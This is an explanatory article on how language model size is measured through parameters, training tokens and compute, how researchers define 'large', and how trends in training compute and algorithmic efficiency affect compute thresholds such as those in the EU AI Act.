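# What makes a language model "large", and how the abilities of larger models are forecast

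## How the size of a language model is measured

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes a probability for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and computes new probabilities for the next one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their collection of web pages contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word.

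The models behind such products are now usually called "large language models", but there is no agreed threshold for "large". Whether a model qualifies depends partly on whether researchers measure its parameters, training text or computation, because a model can rank high on one measure and low on another.

### Training and use

A model computes its probabilities from the passage and from its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, so the model's predictions are useless at first. Pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, improves the predictions by running an enormous amount of existing text through the model. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely.

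The loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one in a hundred gives 4.6, so lower is better. Two models' losses are comparable only on the same text and with the same vocabulary, since cutting the text into different tokens changes the loss.

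A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions or following instructions. Further training, called post-training, turns it into a useful assistant, reasoner or agent. Some of this is supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token prediction, on example answers of the desired kind. Some is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well.

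Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. It matters more than it used to because recent models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but it can still pick up a task from examples in its input. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They typically put 10 to 100 solved examples of a task before the question, and on some tasks GPT-3 then matched models that had been specially trained on thousands of examples.

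### Parameters, tokens and compute

The oldest way of stating a language model's size is its number of parameters, N, which can be calculated from the network's design. Most language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that stacks many similar layers. For these, Kaplan and colleagues give the approximation N ≈ 12 × layers × width², where width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives 174 billion parameters, close to the published figure of 175 billion. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the table that converts tokens into numbers, while others include it, but in a big model that table is a small part of the total.

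D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the example of a model trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, for which D is 10 trillion.

Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic steps that training takes. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second is something else, the speed of a chip.) For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, a short formula connects the three quantities:

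C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes for each of the model's N parameters on each of the D tokens. In the forward pass, where the model computes its prediction, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, where the training program works out how to change the parameters, takes about 4. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, explains that the program makes two computations for each layer in the backward pass. It computes how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs to carry the calculation back to the previous layer. Each computation takes about as many operations as the forward pass.

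For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the sum is

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

One Nvidia H100 chip, which can do at most 989 trillion operations per second, would need about ten years at full speed to do the arithmetic used to train GPT-3. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

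The approximation is close to detailed counts where researchers have checked it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The formula mainly leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier tokens in the passage, which grows with the passage's length. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this work adds about 1.4% to the forward pass of GPT-3, which read at most 2,048 tokens at a time. In a network of the same width, it would equal all the other work at around 147,000 tokens, so 6ND can be far too low for training on very long documents. Kaplan and colleagues therefore state the condition that the width should be well above one twelfth of the passage length. The European Commission repeats this condition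 with the number of parameters in place of the width, apparently by mistake, and practically any language model meets that version.

For post-training, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts supervised fine-tuning at the same 6 operations per parameter per token. It counts reinforcement learning at 10 operations per parameter for each token of an attempted answer: 2 to generate the token, 2 to process it with a separate reference model, and 6 to train on it. Without the reference model, the total is 8.

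### When the measures disagree

DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, had evidence from over 400 smaller training runs that models of Gopher's generation had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, they used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

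Researchers compared Gopher and Chinchilla on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Results on such tasks are called downstream performance, to distinguish them from the loss. The best known of these benchmarks, MMLU, consists of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and random guessing scores 25%. Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, Gopher averaged 54.4% and Chinchilla 65.1%. Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, also takes less computation to use. It needs about 140 billion operations to process each token in a forward pass, compared with 560 billion for Gopher.

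Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with similar amounts of compute on any of the available figures, although Gopher has four times as many parameters. The short formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) uses slightly different token counts and lists 5.46 × 10²³ and 5.63 × 10²³. Hoffmann and colleagues give 5.76 × 10²³ for Gopher, or 6.3 × 10²³ by a finer count, so the figures differ by about a quarter even for this well-documented model. A bigger caveat is that Chinchilla also had a different optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) and a few other changes. These changes improved results on their own in tests on smaller models, so they probably account for some of Chinchilla's gain. The comparison also rests on a single pair of models, because Hoffmann and colleagues had no other comparable runs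 at that scale.

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter and Gopher on about one. Ratios have since gone far beyond 20 because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio is best only if the aim is the lowest loss for a given training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a small model for much longer, because a small model costs less each time somebody runs it. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B is an extreme case, with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens according to *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data. The model has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but took more compute to train.

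| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Compute (6ND), FLOP | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | about 21,000 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion active, 400 billion total | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | about 1,300 (active) |

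### Total and active parameters

Trinity Large, in the last row, has two parameter counts because it is a mixture-of-experts model. A dense model such as GPT-3 uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the layers contain several parallel blocks called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. The total count includes all the experts and determines how much memory the model needs. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active count, which includes only the parameters used to process one token.

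The N in 6ND should therefore be the active count, and *UberWeb* and Epoch AI both calculate it that way. Using the total count would put Trinity Large's training compute at 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about thirty times too high, and above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act, although the model is well below it. The two counts differ widely in many of the biggest open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token. The total parameter count of such a model is hard to compare with GPT-3's 175 billion, because a dense model that used the same compute would be much smaller than one that used the same memory.

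### Estimating compute that developers do not publish

Many developers of leading models now publish neither N nor D nor C. Outsiders who want a figure for compute have two main methods. If they can find out the parameters and the training tokens, they use 6ND or a more detailed count of operations. If they know something about the hardware, they multiply four numbers:

C = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilization

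Utilization is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve during training. It falls well short of 1 because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for its public database of models, puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30–50%. Since utilization is often a guess, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

On a handful of models where Epoch AI could apply both methods, the results differed by a factor of 1.7 at most. Both calculations require a well-documented model, however, so this comparison leaves out the undocumented models, which are the hard cases. An example in the European Commission's guidelines shows how the hardware method can go wrong. The Commission estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, based on 370,000 hours on H100 chips and an assumed utilization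 of 50%. By 6ND, a model that small would have had to process around 100 trillion tokens to use that much compute, but no model in *UberWeb*'s list trained on more than 36 trillion. Most likely the chips ran far below half their peak, or the hours include work other than the training run.

Missing details make estimates of training compute less certain. For MedBERT, a model trained for a week on one chip, Epoch AI notes that nobody reported the precision of the arithmetic, which alone could change the estimate fourfold. Epoch AI's database sorts its estimates into three grades, each with a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on secondhand reports about hardware and training time. A speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP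 could mean anything from GPT-3's compute to more than half of Grok 4's. The Commission expects developers, who have their own records, to get within 30%.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score. These estimates cannot serve as evidence that compute predicts scores, because they are based on that assumption, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of any analysis of that question.

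These uncertainties also affect the term "frontier model", which means a model among the most capable, or most heavily trained, of its time. Epoch AI, in a study of training runs since 2018, counted a model as frontier if it was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest that regulators use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Laws have their own definitions. One advantage of ranking by compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But Erben and colleagues also warn that the link between pretraining compute and ability has weakened, as developers get more of their gains from letting models reason for longer when they are used and from training on text written by other models.

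## What researchers have meant by "large"

The phrase "large language model" is older than the chatbots people now associate with it. Researchers have applied it to very different kinds of model, and the number of parameters their definitions require has varied by a factor of about 10,000 in work published since 2023.

### From word counts to GPT-3

The phrase appeared in the title of a Google paper, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007). The paper describes n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of n-grams, or sequences of n words. To estimate how likely "tea" is after "a cup of", such a model divides the number of times "a cup of tea" occurs in the training text by the number of times "a cup of" occurs. Many good sequences never occur even in a huge text, so the model needs a fallback, typically the counts for a shorter sequence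 such as "cup of tea". Brants and colleagues introduced a fallback rule, Stupid Backoff, that takes little computation. They trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, and their models held up to 300 billion n-grams.

The biggest 2007 model was trained on two trillion tokens, nearly seven times as much text as GPT-3, and it also had more parameters if each stored n-gram counts as one. But it could only score word sequences, which helps a translation program choose the most fluent of several candidates. Comparing parameter counts means little when models work in such different ways.

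Machine translation researchers kept using the phrase "very large language model" for years. *Very Large Language Models*, a bibliography for that field, lists papers mostly from 2006 to 2014, which usually deal with how to store the model. Researchers spread a model over many machines, kept it on disk, or saved space by storing its probabilities less exactly. In this literature, a very large model was, more or less, one that did not fit in a computer's working memory.

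The word next appeared as a product label in 2018, when Google released two versions of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) gives the sizes of BERT-Base and BERT-Large as 110 million and 340 million parameters. *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (2024) lists OpenAI's GPT-1 (2018) at 117 million parameters, GPT-2 (2019) at 1.5 billion and GPT-3 (2020) at 175 billion. GPT-3 was about 500 times the size of BERT-Large, which had come out two years earlier. Google's PaLM reached 540 billion parameters in 2022, and Kimi K3 now has 2.8 trillion in total.

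Merriam-Webster's entry for *large language model* dates the term to 2018, though as recently as June 2025 it gave 2019. Both years are more than a decade after Brants and colleagues used the words, but the dictionary's date is for the modern meaning. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) also have the modern meaning in mind in *A Survey of Large Language Models*, where they write that the research community coined the term to distinguish models like GPT-3 and PaLM from BERT and GPT-2. They also found that the average number of new papers on the preprint server arXiv with the phrase in the title or abstract rose from 0.40 a day to 8.58 after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Most people who write about large language models therefore took up the term when it was already associated with ChatGPT.

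### Large compared with what?

*On the Uses of Large Language Models to Interpret Ambiguous Cyberattack Descriptions* (2023) remarks that "large" became a relative term once models like GPT-3 arrived. Linguists would say that it always was one. Christopher Kennedy, in a 2007 paper on vagueness and grammar, distinguishes relative adjectives such as "large" and "tall" from absolute ones such as "closed". A door is closed when its opening is zero, whatever other doors are like. The scale of size has no such natural stopping point, so the context has to supply a standard, and it usually does so through a comparison class, the set of things that the speaker has in mind. A large mouse is smaller than a small elephant. Roughly,

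x is large if size(x) > s(C),

where C is the comparison class and s(C) is a standard somewhere above what is ordinary for it.

A definition of "large language model" has to settle how to measure size and which models to compare. BERT-Large was large compared with BERT-Base, and GPT-3 was large compared with all earlier models. Two researchers can agree on every fact about GPT-2 and still disagree on whether it is large, because one compares it with models from 2019 and the other with today's. The standard is also vague, since nobody believes that deleting one parameter could stop a large model from being large. Any exact threshold is therefore a convention.

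"Large language model" has also partly become the name of a kind of model, so people can call an LLM small without contradicting themselves, just as they can call a grand piano small.

### Competing definitions

Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, complain that the field has no working definition of its main object of study, the large language model. They do not expect everyone to adopt the same definition, but they ask researchers to state which one they use.

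One billion parameters is a common threshold for calling a language model large. *Several categories of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) adopts it and adds that there is no set size for the training data. Jukić's doctoral thesis, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), says that models with more than a billion parameters are generally considered large, though no strict threshold exists. *Model Compression and Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same threshold and calls models around or below it "medium". It also says that large language models go back to BERT and GPT-1, although both are medium by that definition.

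Zhao and colleagues also give inconsistent numbers. Their text says that large language models typically have hundreds of billions of parameters, but gives as an example Meta's LLaMA, whose biggest version had 65 billion. A footnote then sets the survey's scope at more than 10 billion. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Software Testing with Large Language Models*, repeat the "hundreds of billions" definition almost word for word. But their review includes studies of models as small as the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, partly to avoid missing relevant work. They exclude BERT because it is not built to write text, so they chose models mainly by function rather than size. The repeated wording also shows that some definitions are copied, so the number of papers using a definition can overstate how many researchers reached it independently.

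At the low end, *Navigating LLM Ethics* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2024) counts models as large from tens of millions of parameters. *Large language models*, an undated topic page from the engineering association IEEE, requires billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens. GPT-3 would not qualify under the IEEE definition because it was trained on 300 billion tokens.

The newest definitions have moved in opposite directions. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLMs4All* that GPT-2 now looks small and that the smallest versions of current models usually start at 7 billion parameters. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) lowered their minimum from 10 billion to "at least several billion" in the journal version of *A Survey of Large Language Models*. A likely reason is that small models have improved so much. They note that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about as many parameters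 as GPT-2, can match early large language models.

| Source | Year | What counts as large |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers and Luccioni | 2024 | At least 1 billion tokens of training text, with any number of parameters |
| Jiao and colleagues | 2024 | Tens of millions to billions of parameters |
| *Several categories of Large Language Models (LLMs)* | 2023 | At least 1 billion parameters |
| *Model Compression and Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* | 2024 | Over 1 billion parameters |
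| Jukić | 2025 | Generally over 1 billion parameters |
| Zhao and colleagues, journal version | 2026 | At least several billion parameters |
| Ye and colleagues | 2025 | Billions to hundreds of billions of parameters, and new abilities |
| Zhao and colleagues, preprint | 2023, revised 2026 | Over 10 billion parameters as the survey's scope; "hundreds of billions" as typical |
| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | Hundreds of billions of parameters in the definition, 117 million and up in the selection |
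| A current ceiling for "small" models | 2026 | Small means under 40 billion parameters |

The last row shows that "small" and "large" can overlap. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters, so it is large by the preprint's 10-billion rule and small by the 40-billion ceiling. People who call a language model small often mean that it can run on a laptop or a phone, which depends on the hardware.

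In *From Small to Large Language Models*, the statisticians Jeong and Rockova (2025) use "small" in a different sense, for traditional models that a researcher fits to the documents at hand and that summarise text in a few interpretable quantities, such as topics. A 1-billion-parameter transformer would not be small in this sense. They tested both kinds of model on the Federalist Papers, essays from 1787 and 1788, twelve of which have disputed authorship. A small topic model combined with a statistical classifier was better than text representations from BERT, GPT or LLaMA at identifying who wrote the undisputed essays.

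### Rogers and Luccioni's three criteria

Rogers and Luccioni measure size by training text and ignore parameters. Under their definition, a large language model must meet three criteria:

1. It models text and can generate it from context, by selecting likely tokens given a prompt or a passage with gaps. The text can take any form, including characters, pixels and audio.
2. It goes through large-scale pretraining, where "large-scale" refers to the amount of data. For English they propose a minimum of 1 billion tokens, and they say openly that any exact figure is arbitrary.
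3. People use it for transfer learning, which means reusing what a model learned in one task for others, on the assumption that it encodes information useful there. The commonest methods are fine-tuning and prompting.

The billion tokens are raw text. Repeated passes over that text add to D in the compute formula but not to this total. The European Commission's example model has a D of 10 trillion but would count here as having 61 billion tokens.

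N-gram models qualify, in their view, if the corpus is big enough, which would include the models of Brants and colleagues. These models fit the first two criteria better than the third. Nobody can fine-tune or prompt a table of counts as they can BERT or GPT-3. A developer can, however, use the same table in a translator or a speech recogniser, which is perhaps a kind of transfer. Word2vec, a 2013 method for turning words into lists of numbers, does not qualify despite its 100 billion training tokens, because it does not generate text by itself.

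TinyBERT is the most surprising model to qualify as an LLM under this definition. Rogers and Luccioni put it at 4.4 million parameters, about one forty-thousandth of GPT-3. It was made by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a bigger "teacher". It qualifies because its developers distilled it on the same data as the full BERT, 3.3 billion tokens. DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, qualifies for the same reason. The argument for including them is that distillation aims to keep a model's performance while cutting its running costs, and it would be odd if a model stopped being an LLM because it was made more efficient. The definition is harder to apply when a student trains on a modest amount of text generated by its teacher, since it doesn't specify whether the teacher's training text should count too.

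Multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, qualify as large language models as long as they output text, so GPT-4 is included. For these models, the token threshold applies only to the text in their training data. Rogers and Luccioni acknowledge that no good unit exists for measuring the rest, and suggest that a good one would have to distinguish a voice over a blank screen from a video of a conversation.

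They include BERT itself, although they admit that it is a "tortuous" way of producing text. Wang and colleagues exclude BERT on the grounds that it cannot generate text.

The definition is explicit and does not need revising each time someone builds a bigger model, but it includes almost every language model. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model by most standards, was trained on 36,000 times the minimum amount of text. The definition also does not distinguish GPT-3 from BERT, and many developers keep the amount of training text secret. The third criterion depends on how people use a model, so two identical copies could in principle be classified differently.

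### Numbers, ranks and abilities

Nearly all of these definitions of "large" set the threshold at a fixed number, a place in a ranking, or the size where new abilities appear.

A fixed number is the most convenient definition of "large". A survey author can use it to decide which models to include, and other people can repeat the selection. A developer can also check a planned model against it before training starts. But it becomes outdated as training keeps growing. It can also be ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model such as Trinity Large, which meets the "hundreds of billions" standard by its total parameter count but not by its active count. And models with the same number of parameters can differ in ability, as GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B do.

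Epoch AI and Erben and colleagues both rank models by training compute. A ranking adjusts automatically as the field advances, which suits anyone who wants to follow the leading developers. But a model can drop out of the ranking without changing, and a developer cannot be sure of a new model's place until competitors have released theirs. Compiling the ranking also requires figures for every serious candidate, including those whose developers disclose little. And a ranking is a poor guide to what a model can do, because there is always a top ten, however weak or strong the models in it are.

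Some researchers define "large" by a model's abilities, to reflect why people wanted a new term. Zhao and colleagues trace the modern term to differences such as GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its input, which GPT-2 could not do well. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) goes furthest, saying that the AI models considered LLMs are those with "emergent phenomena", meaning more complex abilities that appear once a model's size passes some critical point. Shu, Li and colleagues, in *Large Language Models*, include both performance and computing in their standard for "large".

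A critical point at which abilities suddenly appear would be a much better boundary than a round number, but researchers dispute whether abilities really appear this way, so a definition that relies on it is also open to dispute. Zhao and colleagues retreat from the idea in the journal version of their paper. Citing recent studies, they write that the famous jumps came largely from the choice of measurement and a limited range of model sizes, and they propose the milder term "typical abilities". Even in their earlier preprint, they conceded in a footnote that some large language models may lack emergent abilities, which would be impossible if those abilities were what made a model large.

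Defining "large" as having emergent abilities would also be circular. An emergent ability is usually defined as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so "large models have emergent abilities" would be true by definition and no experiment could test it. To study whether large models have emergent abilities, researchers need a measure of size that does not depend on those abilities.

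### Foundation models and frontier models

The newer term "foundation model" avoids the word "large". Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford proposed it in 2021 for a model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Rogers and Luccioni, who quote this definition, point out that it resembles their second and third criteria but has no threshold. It is also wider, because the data need not be text, so a model of proteins or images can be a foundation model without being a language model. But an n-gram model can be a large language model by Rogers and Luccioni's criteria, though few people would call it a foundation model.

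Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2023) defined "frontier models" as highly capable foundation models that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and acknowledged that "sufficiently dangerous" is vague. Epoch AI instead uses "frontier" for models at the top of a ranking. A model that could help someone build a weapon would drop out of the top ten once ten larger models were released, but it could still count as a frontier model under the 2023 definition because it would be no less dangerous.

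## Why a fixed size threshold goes out of date

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) calls a model "large-scale" if its training took at least 10²³ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, only two models reached that level in 2020, but more than 40 did in 2023. By May 2025 the number was at least 324, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The label once picked out the biggest models in the world, but it now applies to fairly ordinary ones, including the small Qwen3-1.7B.

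As training runs grow, more and more models exceed any fixed threshold. Meanwhile, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, and they have found ways to improve a model without a larger pretraining run, so very capable models can stay below the same threshold.

### The largest training runs keep growing

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That is a doubling every 5.2 months. At this rate, the time it takes the frontier to move from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP is

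ln(100) / ln(5) ≈ 2.9 years.

Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× per year for the growth in compute used to train frontier models. After 2.6 to 3.3 years of growth at those rates, a model at the frontier today would have 1% of the compute of the largest models.

The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million hours on H100 chips, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. These figures rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. If they are right, the chips ran at about 57% of their peak speed, above the usual 30–50%. The compute may therefore be somewhat overestimated, unless xAI did part of the arithmetic in a faster, less precise format.

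Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run of December 2026 would be about ten times as big as Grok 4's, but Epoch AI lists no model that large. Growth in the largest runs may have slowed, or developers may not have published enough for outsiders to tell.

Old thresholds have become easy to pass with existing hardware. GPT-4's training lasted 90 to 100 days, but Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat it 23 times a month. If that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, the site could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 hours.

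The length of training runs is one of several limits that could slow the growth in training compute. Developers have lengthened their runs by about 1.4× a year, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who started later could use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

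Chip supply could have a bigger effect. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by only 2.5× a year. Leading developers have increased their computing power faster than that by taking a rising share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that total production will constrain them more once their share is large. At 2.5× a year, the move from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP would take five years. Epoch AI expects power and chip manufacturing to become a problem before training data does. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* is more pessimistic about data. It forecasts that pretraining compute will grow only 11-fold between 2028 and 2031, by which time the largest model would have a fifteenth of the training text it needs. Limits like these would only delay a fixed threshold going out of date.

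### The same ability takes less compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If efficiency improves threefold in a year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute. The improvements come from better data as well as better network designs and training methods, so the word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

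Much later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used data on about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, including each model's parameters, training tokens, date and loss on standard texts. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the parameters N and the tokens D. Their version treats a newer model as if it had more of both than it really has:

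effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

Here "years" is the time since a reference date, and a and b are fitted parameters. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the combined rate a + b. In the best fit, effective compute doubled every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), or grew about 2.7× a year.

The other common method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least compute so far, and fit a line to their compute over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. Across different levels of ability, the compute needed falls by a median of 16× a year and a weighted average of about 60×.

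Most other estimates fall between these. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability and got higher rates than earlier work, about 6× a year by their main method. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates, one of them for the compute needed to run a model rather than train it, and got 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at 1.6× a year if the model's size and data stay fixed. Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. The error bars in the studies he collected run from 1.1× to 300× a year. His best guess, which includes post-training, is 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

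These differences compound quickly. Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP today. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a developer could match it three years later with 10²⁵ / g³ FLOP:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Compute for the same ability after three years |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6× | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5× | 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
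| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 1 × 10²² FLOP |
| MIRI, median and weighted average | 16× to 60× | 2.4 × 10²¹ to 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

Even at 2.5× a year, the later model would be at about one-sixteenth of a threshold that the original had just reached. At 10× a year, it would be at one-thousandth, and a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could train it in under ten months.

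The highest and lowest figures partly measure different things. MIRI's figure is for "catch-up" progress, meaning how fast other developers can match an existing ability using little compute. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. Matching such models with less compute is not much of an advance. Catch-up progress is still arguably the right measure for a compute threshold, since it reflects how much compute a later developer needs. But if the objection is right, part of the gain is a one-off correction, and it would be wrong to compound it over three years as the last row of the table does.

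The statistical estimates also have problems. The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Ho also finds it hard to see where a 10× gain each year would come from. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, it would compound to a factor of a million, yet the two networks are not very different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data.

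*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, based on experiments. The 2024 study implied a total gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small transformers, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. All the changes together accounted for less than 10×, but the advantage of the transformer itself grew with scale. An LSTM, the standard kind of network before 2017, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extrapolating, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 3,360× by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and from Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data.

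If they are right, gains measured at large scale overstate the gains available at small scale, and the later models in the table would need more compute than it shows. But the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusion requires extrapolating them to 10²³. They also provide little evidence about data and none about post-training. Small models do seem to have improved a lot, whatever the cause. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, which Ho translates into an improvement of 2× to 5× a year.

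### Gains without a larger pretraining run

The estimates above mostly leave out post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. Researchers can still measure its effect by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement in scores. Ho's review cites estimates of 5× to 30× for individual post-training techniques, and roughly 10× for early reasoning models on benchmarks of science questions (GPQA) and competition mathematics (MATH). Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the gain from reasoning models as comparable to the invention of the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. The 10× estimate may not apply to tasks where reasoning helps less.

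OpenAI's small reasoning models show what this means for a threshold. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10²⁵ FLOP because of their small size, and puts the much larger GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵. Yet all three small models, when set to reason at length, score higher than GPT-4.5 on the scale made by Ho and colleagues:

| Model | Ability score | Training compute (Epoch AI) |
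|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | Probably below 10²⁵ FLOP |
| o3-mini | 2.29 | Probably below 10²⁵ FLOP |
| o4-mini | 2.47 | Probably below 10²⁵ FLOP |

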